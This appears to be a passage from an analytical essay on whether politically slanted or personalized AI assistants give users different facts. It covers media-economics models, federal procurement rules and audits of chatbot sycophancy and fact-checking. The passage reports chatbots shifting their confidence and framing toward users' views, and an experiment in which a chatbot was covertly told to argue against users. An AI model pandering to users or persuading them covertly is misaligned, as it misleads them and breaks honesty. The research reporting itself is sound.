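A split can still happen without prices if people refuse to follow sources they disagree with. *Social networks, confirmation bias and shock elections* (Gallo and Langtry, 2026) models media organizations that care only about audience size. Each person follows the organization closest to their own view, but confirmation bias stops them from following one that is too far from it. As this bias gets stronger, the most extreme organization becomes more extreme.

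For example, suppose people's views are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and there are two sources. If people accept any source within 0.5 of their own view, both sources can take the position 0.5 and share the whole population. If people accept only sources within 0.25, a source at 0.5 cannot reach anyone below 0.25 or above 0.75. The sources do better at 0.25 and 0.75, where each has half the population to itself. They have moved apart, but unlike the newspapers, they stay within the range of their audience's views.

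So for free assistants, the case for a split depends on users leaving when they hear something unwelcome. It isn't enough that they would prefer a more agreeable answer.

### Leaving facts out and getting them wrong

The sources in *The Market for News* slant the news by leaving facts out, never by inventing them. If there are 100 facts about the economy, 60 favourable and 40 unfavourable, an optimistic newspaper could drop 20 of the unfavourable ones, making 75 percent of what it prints favourable. A pessimistic one could drop 30 of the favourable ones, lowering the share to 43 percent.

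Someone who read both newspapers would see all 100 facts. Mullainathan and Shleifer call this person the "conscientious reader" and find that disagreement among the public helps such a reader. If the whole public leaned one way, both newspapers would leave out the same facts, and reading the second would add nothing. But most readers see only one source, and competition makes their news more slanted.

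Unlike newspaper readers, an assistant's users can ask it questions. If a pessimistic assistant leaves out last quarter's unemployment rate, a user can ask for it, and the assistant must then supply the figure, refuse or get it wrong. The model therefore predicts more directly that users will form different pictures of the economy than that assistants will give different verdicts on the same claim. For verdicts to differ, an assistant must keep its slant even when a user asks about a fact directly, and a flat error is easier to expose than an omission. Some developers may accept that risk, as Gab seems to have done in Arya's leaked instructions on climate change.

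### Owners with political aims

An owner who cares about politics may accept lower profits to tailor an assistant to their own beliefs instead of their customers'. Competition would then restrain them only if the losses became too large to bear.

Grok is the best-documented case. Fortune (2025) reports that a July 2025 change to its system prompt instructed it to assume that some information from the media was biased. Musk had earlier criticized Grok for "parroting legacy media". After the change, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

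An instruction like this could split assistants on facts more deeply than the newspaper model allows. In that model, both newspapers slant the same data. An assistant that discounts one set of outlets starts with different data, so it can reach a different verdict even while reporting its evidence faithfully.

Musk had only partial control over Grok's answers. The New York Times put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok. According to FlowingData (2025), by 11 July 2025 updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy, but to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion. The survey measured ideology, so it doesn't show how many of Grok's verdicts on checkable claims changed.

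### The federal order on "woke AI"

Governments can also influence assistants as customers. Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" forbids manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, and they can meet this transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt.

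The two principles can conflict. The order names DEI as a dogma but names no right-wing one. Its definition of DEI includes distorting facts about race or sex, but also "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. Some claims about these concepts can be checked, such as whether employers call back fewer applicants when only the name on the application changes. A model that reported the evidence would follow the first principle, but an official might think it broke the second.

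The order applies only to what the government buys, and Trump wrote in it that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. But he also encouraged all American companies to "join us in rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

Officials have mostly applied the order by asking vendors for documentation. In December 2025 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, issued instructions to agencies in the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which restated the second principle without the words "such as DEI". At a minimum, vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides and a way to report bad answers. Agencies can also ask for system prompts, the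 results of the vendor's own bias tests and other information. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the memo expires after two years unless the budget director extends it. Hickok (2026) criticized the memo on the legal site Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then drafted a contract clause. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Their complaints included its "unbiased AI principles". *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that this phrase has mostly disappeared from the final clause, along with the ban on partisan judgments. Contractors must now make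 "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually. They must also tell the government within seven days about any change that materially increases bias. The government may test a model for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and may stop using the model at any time.

The GSA clause took effect on 19 October 2026. A day later the Pentagon issued guidance that kept both of the order's principles. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes templates that military buyers can adapt for each purchase, although the order itself is mandatory.

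None of these documents lists correct answers, but the GSA's broad right to test and suspend models gives officials room to penalize answers they dislike, and a developer with large federal contracts might avoid such answers. Courts offer some protection against harsher measures. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge ruled against the administration's attempts to punish and ban the company, finding them unlawful, including the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk.

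Pressure from one large customer pushes every developer in the same direction, so it would not obviously make assistants disagree. If every developer complied, assistants would agree more, perhaps on a false answer. Assistants would disagree if some developers complied and others refused, or if a developer made a separate version for the government. Soon after the order was issued, the main companies presented themselves as neutral. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Anthropic and OpenAI both published studies meant to show that their models had no ideological bias.

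### Vance's speech and the reply

In a speech at Samford University in Alabama on 1 December 2026, after the Republicans' midterm losses, Vice President JD Vance said that the creators of nearly every powerful AI model, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk", are "extremely secular in their religious views and extremely progressive in their politics" (Webindia123, *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views*, 2026). He predicted that they would build their worldview into every answer and "filter the information they want you to see". Zimmermann's *Vance warns of political bias in AI models* (2026) reports that he presented this as a threat to free speech.

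Vance said, as an example, that Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it couldn't report an intruder's race or gender. If this happened as he described, the model withheld information but did not state anything false, much like the newspapers that leave out half the unemployment figures.

Four days later, Molloy (2026) replied in the New Republic, in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, that Vance had made an exception for Musk, "the one guy who’s been caught doing it". The record on Grok supports her claim about Musk, but it doesn't refute Vance's broader complaint, because most general assistants do lean left on tests of opinion. Vance alleges that the developers intended this lean, which those tests don't show.

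Vance and Molloy both think an owner's politics can reach users through an assistant, but they worry about different owners. If voters on each side come to think the same way, they may trust only the assistants their own politicians approve of. Vance had already called himself "a Grok guy" and Grok the "least woke" assistant in a November 2025 interview, according to NDTV's *I'm A Grok Guy*.

### The cost of entering the market

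A new newspaper has to hire reporters and editors and find a way to reach readers. A television channel also needs studios and a place on cable or satellite. Someone who wants to make a partisan assistant can rent an existing model or download a publicly released one, then write a system prompt and choose some sources.

Lower costs make smaller audiences worth serving. If each user brings in $10 a year, a channel that costs $100 million a year to run needs 10 million users to break even, while an adapted assistant that costs $1 million needs 100,000. That is about the 2022 estimate for Gab's whole network. A wealthy donor or a political campaign could also run such an assistant at a loss.

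The products that Brookings tested in 2025 suggest that cheap adaptation had limits. Trump Media seemed to have changed little in Truth Search besides the sources. Truth Search cited conservative outlets, sometimes on unrelated subjects, but its answers still placed it on the left in both political quizzes Brookings used. Gab had changed Arya more thoroughly. Arya rated Republicans at 70 out of 100 and Democrats at 20, while nearly every other assistant stayed neutral or declined to rate them. But when Brookings repeated its 80 questions, Arya's answers varied on 42.5 percent of them, and it sometimes scrambled the answer options into forms such as "agreeStrongly".

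Both products date from 2025, and better models to build on have come out since. Because entry costs little, there could be many partisan assistants, but this does not show that a developer can easily make one that is wrong about chosen facts and reliable about everything else.

### One assistant for work and another for politics

The strongest objection to this case is Vox's commercial argument that the customers who pay for a general assistant need it to do accurate work. In the model, their demand for accuracy makes χ large for the whole product. If χ is nine times φ, the two reports in the original example are only 0.2 apart.

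Defenders of the case can reply that the same person may want different things from different assistants, and could do their accounts with one and ask the other about the president. A false belief about crime rates does almost no harm to most people who hold it, because one vote hardly ever decides an election. For an assistant that handles only politics, χ might therefore be a ninth of φ. The reports would then be 0.92 and −0.88, close to what each audience already believed. Vought's memo also distinguishes between uses, noting that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents.

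The reply works only if people open a second assistant, and at the end of 2026 few do. But one company could offer both kinds of answer in a single product. NDTV reports that xAI has given paying users of Grok 3 an optional "Unhinged" mode, though it changes the chatbot's personality and not its politics. Mullainathan and Shleifer considered a similar case, in which a single owner has two newspapers. The owner would slant them differently to suit different readers but, with no rival to differ from, would not go beyond the most extreme readers' views. In the example with beliefs from −1 to +1, the two reports could be up to 1 apart, compared with 1.5 for competing owners.

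## The case that assistants agree on single claims but tell users different things

The newspapers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model never print anything false, but they slant the news by choosing which facts to report. Two assistants that did the same could give the same verdict on every claim users put to them and still leave their users with different pictures of the world, because each would volunteer different facts.

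This third position combines the other two positions' points that an assistant can lose its reputation by answering a direct question falsely, and that people with different politics like to hear different things. On this view, a developer can please both sides by changing only the emphasis, without giving any answer that a rival could expose as false.

### Ten facts, three at a time

Suppose there are ten facts about a president's economic record, five favourable and five unfavourable. A tester asks two assistants an open question about the record, and each has room for three facts in its answer. If one picks three favourable facts and the other picks three unfavourable ones, their answers have no facts in common, even though the assistants would agree on all ten if the tester asked whether each was true.

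How far the users' beliefs diverge depends on how they think their assistant chose its facts. Suppose each user thinks it equally likely that seven, five or three of the ten facts are favourable, and assumes the three facts in the answer were picked at random. Of the 120 ways to choose three facts from ten, 35 give three favourable facts if seven of the ten are favourable, 10 do if five are, and 1 does if three are. A user who hears three favourable facts should then be 76 percent sure (35/46) that the record is mostly good and only 2 percent sure that it is mostly bad. The other assistant's user, who hears three unfavourable facts, should be 76 percent sure that it is mostly bad.

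A user who knows that the assistant always picks favourable facts learns nothing from its answer, because it could have found three favourable facts in any of these cases. So selective emphasis misleads people most when they don't know about it. An openly partisan assistant may do less harm in this way than a general one whose users believe it is neutral.

Users can ask follow-up questions, but they have to know what is missing. Answers can also differ by chance rather than slant. Two assistants that each chose three facts at random from the same ten would have less than one in common on average, and none 29 percent of the time. An audit therefore has to check whether answers to different users differ more than repeated answers to the same user.

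### Why rivals would choose different facts

In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, sources differ because readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. Perego and Yuksel's *Media Competition and Social Disagreement* (2022) reaches a similar result in a model where readers want only useful information and sources have no political aims.

Their example is a new health care bill. It could improve the quality of care, which everyone wants. It could also widen the budget deficit and extend coverage to more people, and readers disagree about how much these two effects matter or whether they are desirable. Each news source has limited journalists and airtime to divide among the three effects. Each reader chooses one source and then approves or rejects the bill.

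If a source spends a share *x* of its capacity on the common concern, the quality of care, its value to a reader is proportional to

√*x* + √(1 − *x*) × cos(*d*)

where *d* measures how far the reader's other priorities are from those of the reader whom the source targets. The cosine is 1 for the targeted reader, 0 for someone who cares only about the other issue, and −1 for someone who wants the opposite. When *x* is 1, the source is worth 1 to everybody. When *x* is 0.5, it is worth 1.41 to the targeted reader, 0.71 to the reader with a different issue and nothing to the reader with opposite wishes.

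A single source serves everyone, so it devotes all its capacity to the quality of care. As rivals enter, each source keeps only the readers near its target and gains by specializing. The table shows the correlation between two readers' opinions of the bill, based on Perego and Yuksel's formulas. The correlation can't exceed 0.5 because each reader also picks up some random error.

| Number of sources | Capacity spent on the common concern | Correlation if the two readers care about different issues | Correlation if they want opposite things on one issue |
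|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 55% | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 51% | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Very many | 50% | 0.25 | 0.00 |

No source lies, and readers learn more about what matters to them at a lower price. But each reader is also affected by how everyone else votes. Perego and Yuksel prove that once there are more than about 22 readers, extra competition leaves all of them worse off on average, because other people's votes depend less on the concern they share. Even a bill that every reader would support with full information becomes less likely to pass.

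The result depends on sources having limited capacity because, as Perego and Yuksel point out, every source would otherwise report everything. An assistant has ample room to answer questions about care, the deficit and coverage. But the user's attention is still limited, so the model fits a short answer to an open question much better than a long exchange. The result depends less on the assumption that each reader has one source. When Perego and Yuksel let readers divide a fixed amount of time among several sources, a very competitive market still left readers worse off than a single source did.

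With very many sources, each reader finds one that suits them perfectly. Perego and Yuksel call this the "Daily Me", borrowing the term from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Newspapers can approach it only through competition, because each prints one edition for all its readers. An assistant with memory can write a different answer for each user, so one company could produce the same effect without rivals.

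Some evidence supports the model's picture of the public. Perego and Yuksel cite a large survey by Angelucci and Prat in which supporters of different parties knew about different political facts. But they also cite a model by Galperti and Trevino in which competition for attention makes sources cover the same things, even when readers would value variety.

Sources may divide readers even when those readers have the same politics. In Jann and Schottmüller's *Manufactured Ignorance* (2025), readers have no prior bias and want to learn about the world and about what their neighbours think. Media outlets deliberately make their reports less informative so that readers cannot easily swap one outlet for another, which lets the outlets charge more. This mechanism works through prices, so it applies poorly to assistants that people use for free.

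### The same figures with a different explanation

Facts usually come with an account of what caused them. Eliaz and Spiegler (2024), in *News Media as Suppliers of Narratives (and Information)*, model sources that supply both. In their model, an outcome depends on people's own actions and on circumstances outside their control. The true narrative includes both causes. An "empowering" narrative includes only actions, a "fatalistic" one only circumstances, and a "denial" narrative neither.

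A made-up example shows how these narratives can rest on accurate figures. Suppose training raises a job seeker's chance of finding a good job by 20 percentage points, whether the economy is strong (from 40 to 60 percent) or weak (from 10 to 30 percent). Equal numbers of people look for work in the two economies, but 80 percent train in the strong one and only 20 percent in the weak one.

Of the people who trained, 54 percent find a good job, compared with 16 percent of those who did not. An assistant that gives only these two figures suggests that training raises the chance of a good job by 38 points. Another could leave out training and report that 56 percent find a good job in the strong economy and 14 percent in the weak one. Both assistants would confirm all four figures. They would disagree only if someone asked how much difference the training itself makes, and causal claims like that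 are among the hardest to check.

Eliaz and Spiegler assume that hopeful people stay engaged, so the sources in their model choose narratives that give people hope. When a single media platform serves users with evenly spread preferences, it splits them into two camps, giving one the empowering narrative and the other the denial narrative, and gives neither any real information. When many small sources compete instead, some users get the true narrative with complete information, but the rest get the fatalistic narrative, which is false.

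Perego and Yuksel find instead that a single source serves the public better than competing sources do. The single source in their model sells useful information to everyone, while the one in Eliaz and Spiegler's model sells hope. An AI company that makes its money from paid work is more like the first, and one that makes its money from the time users spend is more like the second.

### What audits of personalization have found

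An assistant can give each user a different answer, so the most direct way to test whether people with different politics get different facts is to compare the answers they get from the same product. Personalization can help users, as a theorem discussed later shows.

The best evidence on real users is *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. It covers 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, in the last four days before the November 2026 midterms. Participants installed a browser extension that sent political questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts, twice with its memory on and twice with it off. The questions included where the Senate candidates stood on corruption, how tariffs had affected the country, and whom to vote for if the cost of living mattered most.

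Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) and were not told whether memory was on. With memory on, answers moved toward the participant's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings usually vary. An answer with memory and one without also differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did, so ChatGPT's normal variation alone does not explain the difference.

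CITP equates 0.12 standard deviations with roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale, so the shift toward the user's party is about 0.08 points. If the shift is the same size for both parties, a Democrat and a Republican would get answers about 0.17 points apart on a scale that spans six points. This average could mean that every answer moved slightly or that one in twelve moved by a whole point.

The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. CITP found no substantial differences in sources or tone and concluded that the slant seemed to come from emphasis. The third position predicts this pattern, though the effect is very small.

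If the judges consistently lean to one side, that would affect their ratings of answers with and without memory equally, so it would mostly cancel out. But CITP notes that a model can often see a user's full name and approximate location even with memory off, so the comparison may miss some personalization. The results are also preliminary and cover only ChatGPT.

An earlier experiment, *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), gave ChatGPT much clearer political cues. It filled ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions with statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters, then asked eight questions on other subjects. The answers changed with the politics that the statements implied. Without any such statements, ChatGPT's answers were most like those it gave to left-leaning users.

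*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok was the only system tested whose answers about guns reflected the user's views on abortion, so other assistants may not carry a user's politics from one subject to another. In February 2026, Grok 3 took a position on abortion in at most 8 percent of its answers to the first question and the first follow-up. By July, Grok 4.3 took a position more readily, and it adapted that position to conservative users but no longer to liberal ones.

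*AI Pandering*, from March 2026, reports much larger effects. Language models played users with various political views and discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok over several turns, without ever stating their ideology. The paper found that the chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations and expressed different levels of confidence in identical facts. It reports that the effect appeared quickly and was strongest with extreme users and, according to the longer abstract, confrontational ones. In some conversations, the chatbots encouraged users to act on their views in the real world.

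Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *ConsistencyAI*, looked at the choice of facts more directly. In November 2025 they asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics. They repeated each request 100 times, each time describing a different American user by details such as age, sex, education and occupation. A program then scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 indicating a match. The average score was 0.86, and models' scores ranged from 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Grok 4. Answers were most alike on the trade deficit and least alike on housing costs.

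When Banyas and colleagues asked whether the border with Mexico was secure, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gave two main kinds of answer, one beginning with the work of the border agency and the other with the length of the border. The average age of the users was 39 for the first kind and 21 for the second. Both openings can be accurate, but they draw attention to different things.

Some of the variation was random. As a control, Banyas and colleagues asked each model one question about genetically modified food 100 times, with the same user description each time. Twenty of the 25 models gave less similar answers to different users than to this one user. If descriptions had no effect and the models were independent, 20 or more models would do this about 0.2 percent of the time. But when the researchers compared only the people, organizations and other names in the answers, the count fell to 14 of 25,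 which is close to what chance would produce. The models may have changed their framing more than the facts they drew on, but a control with one question and one user is weak evidence for either conclusion.

### Why the effects differ so much in size

The Princeton audit and *AI Pandering* both tested ChatGPT in 2026, but the Princeton audit found a barely visible slant, while *AI Pandering* found movement in most conversations. Part of the gap arises because *AI Pandering*'s percentage measures how often a chatbot moved, not how far. If a chatbot moves 0.1 points toward the user in nine conversations out of ten and 0.1 points away in the tenth, it has moved toward the user in 90 percent of conversations, but the average movement is 0.08 points, about the size of the Princeton shift.

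The studies also differed in their users. A language model playing a committed partisan talks about politics in every message, while a real ChatGPT history is probably mostly about work, recipes and homework, with few clues to how the user votes. The Princeton participants also asked separate questions, while the simulated users kept talking and sometimes argued, which gave the chatbots more chances to yield. *ConsistencyAI* described its users mainly by demographic details, which are weak clues to politics. That may be why Grok was the most consistent model there but adapted to users in the two audits that gave it political cues.

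The audits also measured different behaviours. The Princeton judges rated how far an answer favoured one party. *AI Pandering* counted agreement, validation and confidence, which a chatbot can change without choosing different facts. A chatbot that adds "you may well be right" before listing the same evidence is being sycophantic, but it has hardly changed what it emphasises.

*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) scores 18 models on how much their confidence in a claim shifts with the user's. Its prompts cover 349 claims and present users who sound anything from sceptical to convinced but offer no new evidence. Other models estimated how strongly each prompt and each answer supported the claim. A score of 20 means that the answer moves about a fifth as far as the user's view, measured in log-odds. In August 2026, the flagship models scored from roughly 0 (Anthropic's Claude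 Fable 5) to 28 (GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai).

A score of 28 matters much more for uncertain claims than for settled ones. Suppose one user seems 90 percent sure of a claim and another only 10 percent. If the model would tell an undecided user that the claim has a 50 percent chance of being true, it tells the believer about 65 percent and the doubter about 35, so they get opposite verdicts. If it would tell the undecided user 95 percent, it tells the believer about 97 and the doubter about 91, so both hear that the claim is true.

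Scores were higher when the user gave the model a task that assumed a claim was true instead of asking about it. Botas and colleagues kept only tasks in which the model clearly should have questioned the claim, and the flagship models still scored between 17 and 70. At 70, the doubter in the second example would hear about 80 percent instead of 91. So the third position's assumption that verdicts stay the same is safest for well-established claims that a user asks about directly. It is weaker for disputed claims and for tasks that assume the claim is true, such as writing a speech.

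### The sources behind the answers

An assistant that searches the web can mention only the facts it finds, so whoever writes the pages it finds has some control over what it emphasizes. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested this before the midterms. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), NewsGuard's analysts asked seven chatbots election questions and published the results in September 2026. They checked the answers for 12 sites that resemble local newspapers but have undisclosed or little-known political ties, six on the left and six on the right.

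Of the 168 answers, 48.2 percent cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. ChatGPT cited them most often, in 17 of its 24 answers (70.8 percent), and Grok least often, in 7 of 24 (29.2 percent). With only 24 answers from each chatbot, smaller gaps, such as the one between Gemini (10 answers) and Meta AI (9), mean little.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 percent of all answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 percent. The two shares add up to exactly 48.2 percent, so no answer cited sites from both sides. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more during the period, which may explain the imbalance without any preference by the chatbots.

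Novaknown reports that the questions involved the 12 sites, so the rates probably overstate how often an ordinary election question leads to one of them. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem. It sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, and in June it announced its own news chatbot, which draws only on publishers it has vetted (NewsGuard, 2026).

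Other reporting also suggests that chatbots differ in the sources they use. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes Washington Post tests of how often chatbots cited the Ballot Brief, an AI-written site that one man controls. ChatGPT cited it in 22 percent of its election answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75 percent. Claude at first relied on established nonprofit voter guides, but in a second round it often linked to the Ballot Brief too. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT picked up sites posing as local news, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

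Rival assistants that cite the same obscure site will tend to emphasize the same facts, so they may agree because they all found a page that one person wrote. If one company filters out such sites and another does not, their users will read different accounts of the same race, even if neither company meant to favour a party. The problem extends beyond elections. The Malaysian newspaper The Star reports that the chatbots in the Forum AI study cited state-controlled outlets, such as China's Global Times and Russia's RT, in 35 percent of answers about foreign policy.

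### Whether quiet slant changes minds

Differences in emphasis matter less if they do not change what people think. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 American voters. They built a chatbot service running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, which participants used normally for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

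The hidden instructions moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. For a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects amount to changes in support of about 1 and 21 percentage points.

One reason for the gap is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances. But among people the arguments did reach, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's. The passages that mentioned basic income were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

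A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer to testing emphasis. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they randomly set either to present social media more positively or to give a balanced account of the pros and cons. The positive version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the hidden instructions, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A one-sided selection of points can therefore change minds when the conversation is already about the subject, as it is when someone asks an assistant about a candidate.

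Political conversations are a small share of the total. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms. About 0.5 percent concerned elections or voting, and 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues of any kind. But the total is so large that a small share is still many conversations, and even a one-point effect could decide a close election.

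People whose chatbot had the hidden instructions also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they used it about as much during the experiment. A company that tried to influence its users more strongly would probably lose some of them.

The experiment tests an assistant that argues against its users, whereas partisan and personalized assistants mostly lean toward what their users already think. People may be less likely to notice or object to that kind of slant. It also can't change their positions as much, since it mainly gives them more reasons for the view they hold. Its main effect may be to keep them from hearing facts that would have changed their minds. To measure that, researchers would have to give people with the same starting views either a balanced or an agreeable assistant and see who changes their mind when the evidence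 changes.

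## How often assistants with different leanings agree on checkable claims

On the social network X, anyone can tag Grok or Perplexity in a reply to ask whether a post is true, and the bot answers publicly. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected all 1,671,841 such requests made in English from February to September 2025. These requests made up 7.6 percent of people's interactions with the two bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events.

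### Grok and Perplexity on the same posts

The people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite was true of Perplexity. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6 percent of the time. In 13.6 percent of cases, one rated the post true and the other false. The remaining third were milder mismatches, such as a definite verdict from one bot and an uncertain one from the other.

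Both bots were more likely to rate a post as inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account. Grok did this even though most of the people asking it were Republicans and its owner wanted a less "woke" chatbot.

Renault and colleagues also compared the bots' verdicts on 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok's bot agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity's 57.7 percent, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0 percent of the time. Versions of Grok that developers can access directly agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. Some of the bot's disagreements may therefore come from how it works on X, where it replies within about a minute, more than from the underlying model. Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?* that a September 2026 revision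 of the study uses 188 posts. In that version, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3 percent of the time.

In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans from the same study, reading a bot's fact-check made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok. Naming Perplexity had no such effect. Users of two assistants could therefore disagree even when the assistants give the same verdict, because some people discount a verdict from an assistant they associate with the other side.

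### How to read an agreement rate

Two bots that answered at random would still agree some of the time. Suppose, using invented figures, that each calls 40 percent of posts true, 40 percent false and 20 percent uncertain. By chance, both would call 16 percent of posts true (0.4 × 0.4), 16 percent false and 4 percent uncertain, so they would agree on 36 percent. An agreement rate of 52.6 percent would then be only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If each bot instead called 20 percent of posts true, 60 percent false and 20 percent uncertain, chance agreement would be 44 percent, and the same rate would be only 15 percent of the way.

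Flat contradictions were less common than chance would predict. They occurred on 13.6 percent of posts, whereas chance alone would produce them on 32 percent in the first example and 24 percent in the second.

The agreement rate also depends on how many verdicts are possible. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests that X users sent to Grok in January and February 2026. They then had Perplexity's Sonar model check 600 of the questioned posts, 200 for each of Grok's verdicts of true, false and mixed. Among the claims Sonar could settle, it agreed with 84.2 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 percent of its "false" ones, or 82 percent of the two groups combined, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

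This seems far higher than the 2025 figure, but it leaves out the posts Grok called mixed. Perplexity gave a definite verdict on 167 of the 170 mixed posts it could settle, partly because Wack and Warren told it to judge only the central claim. Counting those as mismatches and weighting each of Grok's verdicts by how often Grok gave it lowers agreement to about 65 percent. The two assistants then flatly contradict each other on about 14 percent of posts, almost the same as in 2025. The samples differ, but these figures give little sign that contradictions became rarer.

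An assistant can also give conflicting answers to the same question. Wack and Warren's figures imply that Grok told one user "true" and another "false" about 233 of the posts, which is at least 5 percent of those on which it gave more than one definite verdict. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analyzed about 130,000 posts from the first days of that war and also found conflicting answers. These inconsistencies can look like political disagreement between assistants. If two assistants had the same views but each gave the opposite verdict at random one time in ten, they would agree on only 82 percent of claims (0.9² + 0.1²). A good comparison therefore requires asking each assistant the same question several times.

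The British fact-checking charity Full Fact puts 22 questions to leading chatbots every day. After ten weeks, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reported that the chatbots answered many of the questions reliably but were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

People rarely ask a bot to check something that nobody doubts. Of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample on which Grok gave a definite verdict, it judged 51.4 percent true, so users were sending it claims that could easily have been true or false. The researchers coded 24.4 percent of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no question.

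Agreement on such posts is a poor guide to agreement in ordinary use. If two assistants agreed on 53 percent of disputed claims and 99 percent of undisputed ones, and one in twenty of the claims they made in ordinary conversations was disputed, they would agree on about 97 percent of all claims. The remaining 3 percent would still matter if those were the claims that decide how people vote.

### A left bot and a right bot built on one model

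Grok and Perplexity differ in their models, sources, instructions and users, so comparing them cannot show how much of their disagreement comes from politics. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two bots on the same model, GPT-5.1, and varied only their political sources and instructions. The left bot could search only left-leaning news sites, such as the Guardian and Mother Jones, and had instructions to take a left-leaning perspective. The right bot searched sites such as Fox News, Breitbart and Newsmax and had the opposite instructions. Both had to begin with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, cite at least three sources from their own side and, where possible, cite one or two fact-checking sources such as Snopes.

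In two experiments with 705 Americans, each participant rated how much they trusted eight recent political headlines, discussed each one with one of two partisan bots, and rated it again. Half the headlines were true and half were false, and within each group, half favoured each party. In the first experiment, 412 people used both bots, each for four headlines. In the second, 293 people chose one bot for all eight. The researchers did not tell participants that the bots were partisan, but showed them examples of the outlets that each bot used.

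Across the two experiments, the left bot correctly labelled 90 to 91 percent of false headlines and 88 to 91 percent of true ones. The right bot correctly labelled 85 to 91 percent of false headlines and 80 to 86 percent of true ones. Both bots must therefore have been right on at least about 68 percent of true headlines and 75 percent of false ones, even if they never missed the same headline. The actual overlap was probably higher, since two bots built on one model are likely to mislabel some of the same headlines.

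The verdicts changed people's trust whether they were right or wrong. The table shows the average change on a five-point scale.

| Headline | Bot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
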